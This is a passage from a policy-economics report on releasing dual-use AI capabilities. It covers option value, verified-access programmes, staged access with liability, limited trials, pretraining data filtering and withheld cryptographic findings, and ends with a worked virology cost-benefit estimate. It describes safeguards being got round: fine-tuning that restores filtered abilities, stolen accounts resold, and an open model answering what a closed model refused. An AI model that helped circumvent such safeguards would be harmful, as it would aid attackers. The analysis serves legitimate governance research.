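| A trial with a limited group | What the developer knows before most of the harm could happen |
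| Filtered training data | How useful the model is for one kind of task, to attackers and researchers alike |

### The price of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a positive expected value is not enough to justify an irreversible project. Arrow and Fisher wrote about developing wild land, which nobody can fully restore afterwards. If people will know more later, keeping the choice open has a value, which economists call option value, even to a risk-neutral decision-maker.

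Suppose a capability would bring $60 million a year in benefits for two years, with a 20% chance of also doing $200 million a year of harm. After the first year, everyone will know whether it is harmful. The expected net gain in the first year is 60 − 0.2 × 200, or $20 million. In the second year, a developer that can still choose will offer the capability only if it is harmless, for an expected gain of 0.8 × 60, or $48 million.

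| Choice | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | $20 million | $20 million | $40 million |
| Wait a year, then publish if harmless | 0 | $48 million | $48 million |
| Host now, withdraw if harmful | $20 million | $48 million | $68 million |

Publishing now would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, but waiting is better by $8 million, because it gives up the first year's $20 million gain but adds $28 million in the second year. Hosting adds the same $28 million without the delay, so publishing is better than hosting only if privacy, local use and the other advantages of open weights are worth more than $28 million over the two years.

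Waiting looks good here partly because the example assumes that information about the harm arrives without anyone using the capability, and that no rival publishes an equivalent model. If a rival does publish one after a year, the second year's harm happens whatever the first developer does. With these numbers, waiting is better than publishing only if there is more than a 71% chance (20/28) that the information arrives within the year and no rival publishes by then. If people can learn about the harm only by using the capability, a developer that keeps it locked gives up $20 million a year without learning anything about the harm.

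Hosting is also less reversible than assumed in the table. If attackers could use what they had already learned to still do a quarter of the harm after the developer withdrew the capability, the value of hosting would drop from $68 million to $58 million.

The $20 million is a net figure, and the people who lose from waiting are often different from the people it protects. In the first year, users lose the full $60 million of benefits, while potential victims avoid $40 million of expected harm.

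### Access for verified users

If a developer already refuses a request, answering it for verified users benefits them. As Wybitul argues, they can still accept the refusal, or they can prove who they are and get an answer. Safety need not suffer if the check is strict enough to keep attackers out. Requiring verification for something that was previously open is a harder choice, because it inconveniences legitimate users somewhat even if the system never makes a mistake.

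Anthropic's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes two programmes that gave defenders wider access from the spring of 2026. Project Glasswing offered Claude Mythos to organisations that secure the most critical software, and the original Cyber Verification Program was for vetted security professionals. In October Anthropic replaced both with a larger programme with three tiers.

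| Tier | Who can apply | Work it opens | Users allowed | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations whose staff test defences by attacking them | Authorised break-ins, developing attack tools | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
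| Specialized Access | Organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | The highest-risk authorised tests | 25 | None |

Every tier still prohibits extortion, mass destruction of data and physical damage, and none relaxes the safeguards on biology. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government, and it can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at any time. Anthropic's two-day target for Defense Access is shorter than the seven business days it previously allowed. A company facing a five-day break-in, as Hugging Face did, could now hope for approval before the attack ended.

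OpenAI has similar arrangements. In September it said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). In May 2026 it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which gives vetted groups access to GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* explains that developers of defensive tools can apply from any country, while selected US government and allied partners have a separate route. The first users include Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which wants to develop vaccines against new epidemics within 100 days. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* offers the model for free,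 so small public-health teams can afford to use it.

A developer also has to decide which questions need verification. The research organisation SecureBio sorts the 542 questions in its BioTIER benchmark into three groups: ordinary biology questions that anyone should be able to ask, riskier ones that verified researchers should be able to ask, and a narrow set that models should refuse. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered about 37% of the harmless questions in October and 57% in early November. An estimate based on a model's behaviour at launch can therefore go out of date within weeks.

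### What the programmes have achieved and whom they miss

Published results are sparse. Project Glasswing found more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities between April and July, according to BriefTea's *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, which summarises a Reuters report. Finding a flaw is only useful if someone fixes it before an attacker uses it. For example, if owners fixed 30,000 of the flaws in time and attackers would have used one in 1,000 of those, the programme prevented 30 attacks. If each attack would have cost $5 million, the benefit was $150 million. The benefit is proportional to both the fraction of flaws fixed in time and the fraction of those that attackers would have used, and the number of flaws found does not help to estimate either.

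Anthropic does not treat the count as a success in itself. When Anthropic (2026) announced a larger effort to support defenders, it wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". OpenAI's announcement of Rosalind Biodefense states aims but reports no measured results. In its June plan, *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, OpenAI expects its partners to generate the evidence.

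Small users have the most trouble getting access. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a public record of finding flaws can apply for Red Team Access only if it has a year-old business registration, at least two certified testers, and a client reference or similar proof from the past 12 months. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access. Approved users must generally let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse, which may be difficult for a firm that has promised its clients confidentiality. Cost is another obstacle. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Anthropic has tried to reduce it with $35 million in usage credits for open-source developers.

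Users lose little from being excluded if they have a good substitute. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's post on the blog bede.im, describes a test in which Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. An open model from DeepSeek answered it for five cents in under four minutes, and a molecular biologist scored the answer at 85%, ten points higher than an answer from the older Opus 5. The test used only one question and one judge, but for work of this kind, verified access to a closed model may add very little benefit, and the refusal may prevent very little harm.

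Compromised accounts are a problem even if every approved user is honest. If a programme has 20,000 users and criminals take over 0.5% of their accounts each year, they gain 100 accounts and can resell access to each one many times. Anterola and colleagues' central estimate is that public access to a highly capable model would add about $67 billion a year in cybercrime, so a leak that gave attackers 1% of that access would add about $670 million a year. Anthropic requires approved organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, so a key stolen at a random moment works for three and a half days on average. From 15 December it will stop accepting such keys for Defense Access and require stronger login checks.

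Identity checks also do little to stop an approved user with bad intentions, such as Bruce Ivins, the army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026, found that developers mostly assess the version they offer to the public and give trusted-access programmes less consistent attention. It lists evaluating these programmes first among its five priorities. Testing the public version, with its classifiers running, understates what an approved user or someone who stole an approved account could do.

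### A bank, an attacker and a head start

Giving defenders early access helps only if they use the time. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) studies how to make them use it. In the paper's economic model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for unknown flaws. The bank repairs every flaw it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. The policymaker chooses how long the bank has access to the AI model before the attacker does, and how much of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for.

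Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it. Full liability would lead the bank to spend as much on defence as the harm justifies, but an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly has a reason to hurry, and this cancels part of the benefit of the extra spending.

In an invented example, a breach costs $100 million, and the bank can spend either $5 million or $12 million on defence. The table gives the chance of a breach.

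| Bank's spending | Attacker takes its time | Attacker hurries |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% | 25% |
| $12 million | 10% | 15% |

If the bank is liable for half the harm, spending an extra $7 million on defence would save it at most $5 million, so it spends only $5 million in total. The attacker has no reason to hurry, and the total cost to society is $25 million, made up of $5 million of defence and $20 million of expected harm. If the bank is liable for all the harm, the extra $7 million saves it $10 million, so it spends $12 million and the attacker hurries. Expected harm falls to $15 million, but the total cost to society rises to $27 million.

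A defensive window changes this, because an attacker without the AI model cannot speed up the attack. If the window is long enough for the bank to finish its repairs, full liability reduces the total to $22 million (12 + 10). In Gans's model, too, a longer window never lowers the best level of liability, and a long enough window makes full liability best.

The window also delays everyone else who could use the AI model. Suppose wide access is worth *V* to other users and the window costs them a tenth of that. Suppose also that breaches and defence would cost $10 million if nobody had the AI model. The net value of each policy, in millions of dollars, is then:

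- withholding: −10
- staged access with full liability: 0.9*V* − 22
- immediate release with half liability: *V* − 25

Withholding is best if *V* is below about $13 million, staged access is best between $13 million and $30 million, and immediate release is best above that. Gans similarly concludes that a higher value of wide access can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability. If AI becomes better at finding flaws for both sides, staged access is best in more cases, but the best window does not necessarily get longer.

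These results hold when the bank starts with few flaws for an attacker to find, which may be truer of a large bank than of a hospital with old software and no security team. The hospital might not finish its repairs in any realistic window, and making it liable would not give it the staff to do so. Commey's calculation of the chance that defenders deploy in time also found that their speed limited the value of a head start. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026).

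### Testing with a limited group

A developer can also release a capability to a few users to learn whether it is safe for the rest. In Guerreiro and colleagues' proposal, the regulator can require such a trial because developers would otherwise test too little. Developers ignore part of the harm to others and tend to be more optimistic about that harm than society is.

The value of a trial depends on how much a small group can reveal. Guerreiro and colleagues write the chance of learning the answer as

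(μ / κ)^α

where μ is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number needed to be certain of an answer, and α is below 1. Suppose only a full release is certain to reveal the harm, and the trial covers a tenth of all users. If α is 0.1, the trial has a 79% chance of giving the answer. If α is 0.5, the chance is only 32%.

In the earlier two-year example, the trial would bring a tenth of the first year's gain, or $2 million. The second year would be worth $48 million if the developer has the answer and $20 million if it has to publish without one. With an α of 0.1, the total is about $44 million, more than the $40 million from publishing at once. With an α of 0.5, it is about $31 million, so publishing at once is better.

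Financial regulators already use limited trials. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed. Guerreiro and colleagues also cite Project Glasswing as an example. They recall that when they first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a company would restrict a release to learn about risks.

Glasswing is an imperfect example. In their model, harm grows with the number of users, so a small group causes a small version of the harm that everyone would cause, but the organisations in Glasswing were chosen because they defend important software. We can learn from their experience how many flaws the AI model finds and how often it makes mistakes, but almost nothing about how many criminals would use it or what they would attack. For misuse, α is probably low for questions about what the AI model can do and close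 to useless as a guide to intent, because a vetted trial excludes the people whose behaviour matters most.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Open-weight models need a different kind of partial design, because nobody can check the users of a downloaded copy. Developers can instead filter a dangerous subject out of the training data. Anthropic researchers tried this with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filtering lowered accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33%, measured relative to random guessing, and preserved the model's useful abilities.

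In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute and several universities tested the same idea on protein models. They trained versions of ESM-2, an open model, with and without viral proteins. The strictest filter removed 4.8% of the training entries. They then tested whether each version could fill in hidden parts of a protein, predict the effects of mutations, and predict which distant parts of a protein touch.

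Filtering made the models worse at these tasks for viral proteins but left them about as good for other proteins. From the smallest model size to the largest, a filtered version improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered one at predicting the effects of viral mutations (95% range of 13% to 60%), but 99% as much for other proteins. Filtering therefore had more effect on larger models, which developers worry about most.

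Maiwald and colleagues found that someone with the relevant data could restore the missing ability through further training at modest cost, although the cost rose with the size of the model. They concluded that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard and that developers may also need to control access to the models or the data. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that this weakens an argument developers have sometimes used for publishing weights. O'Brien and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtered language models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool.

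In the protein study, the researchers trained each version only once and used a single family of models, which is relatively weak on viral proteins to begin with. Longer training would probably have increased the filter's effect. Their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, so nobody can convert the results into a change in epidemic risk.

Filtering could still change the result of an estimate if it stops people with little skill. In the earlier example with Commey's baseline rates, release allowed defenders to prevent an extra $50 million of damage a year, while sophisticated attackers caused an extra $31 million and opportunistic attackers an extra $30 million. Suppose a filter stops 90% of the opportunistic harm, doesn't affect sophisticated attackers, and reduces defenders' benefit by a tenth. Release would then bring $45 million in benefits and $34 million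 in harm, turning a net loss of $11 million into a net gain of $11 million. But the gain would last only until someone restored the ability and shared the result, because opportunistic attackers could then download that version.

The filter also takes the ability away from vaccine researchers, who have legitimate reasons to work on viral proteins. A developer could keep an unfiltered version for verified users, but this gives less protection if others can rebuild it. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) introduces a test of whether AI agents can recreate a withheld biology tool from public information, and AISI expects agents to get better at this.

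### Withholding a discovery while defenders move

The same reasoning applies to what a developer discovers with a model. In July 2026, Anthropic published two improved attacks on cryptographic algorithms, the mathematical methods that keep online data private. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them gave researchers useful information without putting existing systems at risk.

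In December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the newer "post-quantum" standards do not share the weaknesses. Both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop similar attacks.

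Announcing a weakness without the method tells attackers that there is something to find, but it makes sense if it also persuades defenders to move faster. Suppose attackers would do $10 billion of damage if they learned the method today, and that the damage shrinks in proportion as organisations replace their cryptography. Without a warning, replacement takes four years and attackers have a 30% chance of finding the method within a year. With a warning, replacement takes two years but the chance rises to 60%. Either way, the method becomes public after a year at the latest, and attackers who find it earlier do so after six months on average.

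| Choice | Systems still exposed after a year | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method now | Not applicable | $10 billion |
| Stay silent for a year | 75% | $7.9 billion |
| Announce the weakness and withhold the method | 50% | $6.5 billion |

If the warning did not speed up replacement, expected damage would be about $8.3 billion, and silence would have been better. The case for the December announcement therefore depends on how many organisations follow the two companies' example, which nobody will know for some time. If the weaknesses allow attackers to read encrypted messages, replacement also cannot protect those they have already copied.

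Withholding the method prevents outside cryptographers from checking how serious the weaknesses are, and an organisation that can afford to replace only some of its systems this year doesn't know which to replace first. The delay also works only until others make the same discovery. Two companies had already made it independently within a few months of each other, and both acknowledge that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research too.

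## A worked estimate for one capability

Suppose a developer has a hosted model that can plan virology experiments and work out why they failed. Both vaccine laboratories and someone trying to make a dangerous virus would want to use it. The developer can keep the capability blocked, as Anthropic did with almost all biology when it launched Claude Fable 5. It can also open the capability to verified researchers, as OpenAI does with GPT-Rosalind, or to all users. The weights stay private in all three cases, so the developer can reverse its decision later.

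The estimate covers one year of access. After that, a rival is assumed to publish an equally capable open model, and the developer's choice stops mattering.

| Input | Value | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Added yearly chance of an epidemic if nobody adds safeguards | 1.1 percentage points | Forecast |
| Share of that risk which the developer's restrictions prevent | Half | Assumed |
| Tail exponent for the death toll | 2, 1 or 0.5 | Assumed |
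| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | Measured, in rich countries |
| Yearly growth in that value | 1.1% | Forecast |
| Discount rate | 3% | Assumed, from US guidance |
| Time until new treatments reach patients | 12 years | Measured |
| Lives those treatments will save each year | 20,000 | Assumed |
| How much sooner they arrive if everyone has access | 3 months | Assumed |
| Share of the benefit that verified access captures | 80% | Assumed |
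| Share of the harm that verified access lets through | 5% | Assumed |

Only two of the eleven inputs are measurements, so the results illustrate the method and say little about any real model.

### What opening to everyone must achieve

Half of 1.1 points is 0.55 points. Multiplying that by the average death toll for each exponent gives the added deaths, and multiplying those deaths by $10 million per life gives the break-even benefit.

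| Exponent | Added deaths per year | Break-even benefit | How much sooner treatments must arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,100 | $11 billion | 25 days |
| 1 | 6,200 | $62 billion | 4.7 months |
| 0.5 | 156,000 | $1.6 trillion | 9.7 years |

The last column requires the present value of a life saved in the future. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) puts the time from finding a drug target to US approval at 10 to 15 years. Discounted at 3% a year, a life saved in 12 years counts for 70% of one saved now. But the value of a statistical life grows with income, by 1.1% a year according to Kearsley's *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (2026), and this growth raises the 70% to 80%. Getting treatments that save 20,000 lives a year one year sooner is therefore worth 16,000 lives today, and 1,100 deaths divided by 16,000 is 0.07 years, or 25 days.

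The 9.7 years in the bottom row is impossible here, because a one-year lead over rivals can't bring a treatment forward by much more than a year. With an exponent of 0.5, the treatments would have to save at least 194,000 lives a year and arrive a full year sooner.

Using the Forecasting Research Institute's like-for-like gap of 0.85 points instead of 1.1 lowers the break-even benefits to $8.5 billion, $48 billion and $1.2 trillion. But Righetti's average toll of 2.5 million deaths, which draws on natural epidemics, would give a break-even benefit of $138 billion, more than twice the middle row.

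Returns to research give a rough check on whether $11 billion is achievable. Jones and Summers calculate that each dollar spent on research returns $4 to $13.3, so $11 billion is the return on $0.8 billion to $2.8 billion of extra research. To produce that return, a capability that made research 2% more productive would have to be used in $41 billion to $138 billion of research a year.

### A lower value of life

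An epidemic would kill people worldwide, and most of them would be poorer than the people whose choices produced the $10 million figure. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives a world average of $2.7 million. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses*, by Pega, Momen and colleagues, gives 3.76 million international dollars, a unit that adjusts for price differences between countries.

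| Value per life | Exponent 2 | Exponent 1 | Exponent 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $14.1 million (US health department) | $15.5 billion | $88 billion | $2.2 trillion |
| $10 million | $11 billion | $62 billion | $1.6 trillion |
| $3.76 million (Pega and colleagues) | $4.1 billion | $23 billion | $585 billion |
| $2.7 million (OECD) | $3.0 billion | $17 billion | $420 billion |

Placing a lower value on each life makes unlocking look better only if the benefits are in money, such as cheaper research. If the benefits are also lives, the benefits and harms shrink by the same proportion, so the break-even times of 25 days and 4.7 months stay the same.

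That holds only if the analyst uses one value throughout. The OECD recommends by default a different value for each country, based on its income. An analyst who valued each American patient at $14.1 million and each epidemic victim at $2.7 million would treat one patient as worth about five victims. For reasons like this, Pega and colleagues want analysts to report separately who gains and who loses.

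Counting years of life instead of lives would lengthen the break-even times. At Kearsley's $611,000 per year of life, five more years are worth about $3.1 million, less than a quarter of the $14.1 million for a whole life. If the new treatments gave each patient only five more years, the 25-day break-even time would become almost four months.

### What verified access captures

Most companies that take drugs through clinical trials can get verified access. GPT-Rosalind's customers include Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI first offered the model only to companies in the United States, then opened it to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. Eligible organisations must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and restrict the model to approved users.

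Small laboratories may find this harder. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements, and the company acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". When access to engineered mice became easier, much of the new work came from scientists who had not used them before, so 80% may be too high.

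The three-month estimate is even less certain. OpenAI reports that the best of ten GPT-Rosalind answers ranked above 95% of human experts on one task involving RNA, but it has published no measurement of how much time the model saves a drug project.

The 5% estimate for harm has slightly more support. In Righetti's model, people with doctorates in laboratory biology are ten times as likely as other science graduates to attempt an attack, and AI help raises the share of them who could make a virus from 20% to 40%. Multiplying Righetti's central values attributes roughly a tenth of the added risk to this group. If vetting and monitoring stop half of that, 5% remains. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five actual cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons.

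### The extra benefit and harm of the last step

With these inputs, opening the capability to everyone brings $40 billion in benefits (20,000 lives × 0.25 years × 0.8 × $10 million), and verified access brings $32 billion. The table shows each option's benefits minus its harm, with keeping the capability blocked counted as zero.

| Exponent | Verified access | Open to everyone | Change from the last step |
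|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +$31.5 billion | +$29 billion | −$2.5 billion |
| 1 | +$28.9 billion | −$22 billion | −$51 billion |
| 0.5 | −$46 billion | −$1.5 trillion | −$1.5 trillion |

In the top row, verified access provides most of the benefit of opening to everyone. Extending access from verified users to everyone adds $8 billion in benefits but $10.5 billion in harm. An analyst who compared only blocking and opening to everyone would miss this and recommend opening, because it is $29 billion better than blocking.

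The result in the top row is close. If verified access captured only 70% of the benefit, the last step would add $12 billion of benefit and be worthwhile. In the middle row, the last step adds $59 billion of harm, more than the total benefit of $40 billion, so it would not be worthwhile even if verified access captured none of the benefit.

Verified access does more harm than good in the bottom row. If the three exponents are equally likely, its average net benefit is $4.9 billion, which is a small margin for an estimate this rough.

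### Ranking the inputs

A sensitivity ranking changes one input at a time and records how far the result moves. Here the result is the net gain from verified access compared with blocking, and its starting value is $28.9 billion, at an exponent of 1.

| Input | Range | Net gain, in billions |
|---|---|---|
| Lives the treatments save each year | 6,700 to 60,000 | $8 to $93 |
| Time gained | 1 to 9 months | $8 to $93 |
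| Tail exponent | 2 to 0.5 | $31 to −$46 |
| Value of a statistical life | $2.7 million to $14.1 million | $8 to $41 |
| Added risk from opening to everyone | 0.11 to 2.75 points | $31 to $16 |
| Share of harm let through | 1% to 25% | $31 to $16 |
| Share of benefit captured | 70% to 90% | $25 to $33 |

The top two inputs affect the total most, but only the tail exponent changes which option is better. For a developer choosing between the options, ranking inputs by their effect on that choice is more useful than ranking them by their effect on the total.

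Changing one input at a time can miss how inputs interact. At an exponent of 1, it hardly matters whether verified access lets through 5% of the harm or 2%. At 0.5, going from 5% to 2% turns a $46 billion loss into a small gain. Righetti found a similar interaction. If 10% of science graduates could make a virus, median deaths would stay below 10,000 a year. If instead one in a million tried each year, median deaths would stay below about 33,000. With both changes, median deaths would exceed 100,000.

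### Simulating over ranges

A simulation varies all the uncertain inputs at once. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Suppose the lives saved, the time gained, the added risk and the share of harm let through each follow a lognormal distribution, with the original value as the median and a 90% chance of falling within the range above. Suppose also that the three exponents are equally likely. These distributions are simple enough that an analyst can calculate the results of a very long simulation without running it.

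Verified access beats blocking in 74% of draws, and opening to everyone beats verified access in about one in six. But verified access loses $21 billion on average, compared with a gain of $4.9 billion using the single values, because the ranges are skewed. The share of harm let through has a median of 5% but an average of 8%, and the added risk has a median of 0.55 points but an average of 0.89. Together, these two ranges multiply the average harm by 2.6, while the ranges for lives and time multiply the average benefit by only 1.6.

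An analyst should report both the 74% and the average, because the 74% alone would make verified access seem fairly safe, and the average alone would not show that it usually does well.

The number of draws matters when rare outcomes dominate the estimate. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) simulated decisions about whether to release new models to defenders first or to everyone, with 150 draws per model. An outcome with a 1% chance would be missing from 150 draws 22% of the time.

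### What it is worth to find out first

The value of information is the expected gain from learning an input before deciding. It is zero if no answer would change the decision. The table goes back to single values to keep the arithmetic short. With those values, verified access is the best option, with an average gain of $4.9 billion. Each input except the exponent has two equally likely values that average to the original one.

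| Input | Possible values | What would change the decision | Value of learning it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent | 2, 1 or 0.5 | 0.5: keep it blocked | $15.3 billion |
| Added risk from opening to everyone | 0.1 or 1.0 points | 1.0: keep it blocked | $8.7 billion |
| Share of harm let through | 1% or 9% | 9%: keep it blocked | $8.4 billion |
| Time gained | 1 or 5 months | 1 month: keep it blocked | $8.2 billion |
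| Share of benefit captured | 70% or 90% | Nothing | 0 |

For example, there is a one in three chance that the exponent is 0.5. Knowing this would let the developer avoid a $45.8 billion loss, so the expected saving from this case is a third of that, or $15.3 billion.

Nobody can learn the exponent without waiting for many more epidemics. The next three inputs are easier to study. Testers could try to get dangerous help through verified accounts, and a developer could give access to a random half of applicants and measure the time gained.

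Repeating the laboratory trial with novices would help estimate the added risk, though imperfectly. In Parry and colleagues' survey, the median forecast of yearly outbreak risk was 0.3% if 5% of participants succeeded and 1.3% if half did. But when 65 of the forecasters saw the actual trial's results, 30 did not change their forecasts.

If the trial pointed to the right value (0.1 or 1.0 points) four times out of five, it would be worth $4.2 billion instead of $8.7 billion. If the developer kept the capability blocked for three months while the trial ran, that would fall to about $2 billion, which is still far more than a trial of 153 people could plausibly cost. The calculation assumes that both values are equally likely. A trial is worth less when people can already guess its result, and Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected only 7% of participants with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat.

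### What a published estimate should state

Two existing proposals cover part of this. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state their conclusion, how it affected their decisions, and any notable disagreements. It also asks how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, or 12 to 24 months if the weights will be public. Commey proposes a release memorandum that names the time horizon and gives each group's chance of having the capability with and without the release. For the virology example, a published estimate could begin like this:

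| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | For one year, no one else offers an adequate substitute, and companies that make DNA keep screening orders |
| Affected groups | Future patients, researchers with and without verified access, and everyone an epidemic could reach |
| Time horizon | One year of access, with health benefits 12 years later |
| Treatment of the tail | Tolls from 100,000 to 8 billion deaths, with separate results for each exponent |

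The estimate should then list the effects it leaves out and which way each would push the result. Accidents may be the largest of these here. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that AI will lead more people to attempt more ambitious experiments, some in laboratories with little safety capacity. The example assumes that misuse under verified access adds 0.0275 points to the yearly risk of an epidemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby estimate that one extra laboratory working on transmissible flu would add between 0.01 and 0.1 points, so accidents could easily do more harm than misuse.

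Economic damage adds to the harm, by about $570,000 per pandemic death according to Righetti. That is 6% of the value of a life if a life is valued at $10 million, or 21% if it is valued at $2.7 million. Better defences against epidemics would reduce the net harm. Assuming a 2% yearly chance of a large natural epidemic, verified access would offset its misuse risk if it prevented about 1.4% of the deaths expected from such epidemics in a year.

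The estimate should include the findings that would reverse it. With the single values and equally likely exponents, blocking becomes better than verified access if more than 5.9% of the harm gets through, or if treatments arrive less than two and a half months sooner. Opening to everyone becomes better than verified access only if it adds less than about 0.009 points of yearly risk, which is too small for any survey or trial to confirm.

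Events can also overturn the estimate. Anterola and colleagues point out that even a large gain in knowledge may help an attacker little while the physical steps remain hard, but that laboratory automation could remove some of those obstacles. Commey would reopen a decision when a comparable foreign model appears, running costs fall sharply, users are seen removing safeguards, or promised defences fail to arrive. In this example, a comparable open model would remove both the case for blocking the capability and most of the benefit of unlocking it.
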